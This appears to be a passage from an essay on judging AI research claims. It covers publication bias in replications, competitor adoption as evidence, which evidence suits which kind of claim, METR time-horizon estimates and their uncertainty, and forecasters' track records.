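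### Tests that nobody published

Replications lose much of their value if only the successful ones are published. If five teams try a useless modification, each with a 10% chance of a false success, the chance that at least one has a success to publish is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. A true improvement would almost certainly produce at least one success, so the likelihood ratio for a successful replication falls from 8 to about 2.4, and the final probability that the improvement is real falls from 64% to 35%. With twenty teams, the chance of at least one false success is 88%, and the final probability is 20%, barely higher than before the replication.

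Readers seldom know how many teams tried a method, so they can give more weight to tests whose results would have been published whether good or bad. One example is the Tencent study of 19 modifications, which reported its failures in the same table as its successes. A single success that someone posts on X because it is exciting deserves much less weight.

### When a competitor adopts the method

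A company that trains a large model with a rival's method is risking a lot of money on it. It has no reason to protect the inventor's reputation, and it has probably tested the method privately first. Outsiders can therefore treat adoption as indirect evidence of how the method performed in those tests.

But companies also adopt methods that are merely convenient. Suppose a competitor would adopt 30% of methods that improve a model at equal compute, and 15% of methods that don't but are cheaper to run or easy to install. The ratio is 2, so adoption alone would take the accepted paper from 18% to 31%. Muon's use in several companies' flagship models is good evidence that it works at scale, but Moonshot's scaling rule also made it easy to switch from AdamW. Companies that adopted Muon later could read Moonshot's results, so their decisions were not independent tests.

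The ratio also depends on the claim. Adoption is strong evidence that a method makes long texts cheaper to process, because cost is one of the main reasons companies adopt anything. It is much weaker evidence that a method gives better answers. A competitor's failure to adopt a method counts for even less. On the same made-up figures, its ratio is 0.70/0.85, or about 0.8, because most companies ignore most good ideas. A company with closed models may also be using the method without telling anyone.

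### Different claims need different evidence

| Claim | What peer review can add | What usually counts for more |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | Clearer exposition, a view of its importance | A machine-checked proof, or a calculation anyone can repeat |
| A benchmark score | A check of the method as described | An outside run on new questions |
| A training improvement | Questions about the comparison | Another team's test against a well-tuned baseline |
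| A forecast | Errors in the model's logic | The forecaster's record |
| The contents of a closed model | Very little | Direct evidence from the company |

Where a proof is published hardly matters once a proof checker has accepted it and someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the announced one. If the proof is written in ordinary prose, expert readers may be the only check, so careful review matters more for it than for anything else in the table.

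A benchmark score needs a margin of error as well as an independent run. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and had often estimated how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone. A digest that reported only the 12-hour estimate would be accurate but suggest far more precision than METR had. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

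The worked example applies most directly to training improvements. A blog post with code, results from several seeds and a tuned baseline deserves more weight than a reviewed paper without them. If the two are otherwise similar, the reviewed paper deserves slightly more weight.

Nobody can check whether a forecast is right before its date arrives. Peer reviewers could have caught the curve that reached infinity from almost any starting point, but they could not have established when AI will match human researchers. Forecasters' track records are more informative than peer review here, though they are short and hard to score. The AI Futures Project judged that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. A separate scorecard, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), counts 14 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed and another 13 as ahead or on track.

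Cotra, who works at METR, erred in the other direction. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Good forecasters err in both directions, so readers should treat a forecast as a range of dates and be wary of both the boldest and the most cautious reading.

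Claims about a closed model are the hardest to check, because referees can't look inside it any more than readers can. A company's own statement is usually the best evidence, especially if it admits something unflattering. An anonymous rumour deserves little weight, however many newsletters repeat it. Base rates can be better evidence than rumours. For example, every open-weight flagship of 2026 in Raschka's gallery is a mixture of experts, so a flagship with an undisclosed architecture probably is too, although closed developers may have found something different.

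### When is a digest enough?

A digest is usually enough for learning that a method exists, following the general direction of a field or deciding what to read next. A mistake does little harm here. Readers should check the original before quoting a number, spending money on a method or repeating a claim about cause and effect, because these depend on conditions that digests often leave out.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article about METR's November update, so its readers are two steps from the research. It gives them enough for a general picture: models are improving quickly at work that a computer can check, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI useful.

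Readers also read that METR's original graph showed task length doubling every four months. Kwa and colleagues give seven months for the trend since 2019. Four months may be fair for a more recent period, but the difference matters for projections. Over a year, task length grows by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four months, and by about 3.3 if it doubles every seven.
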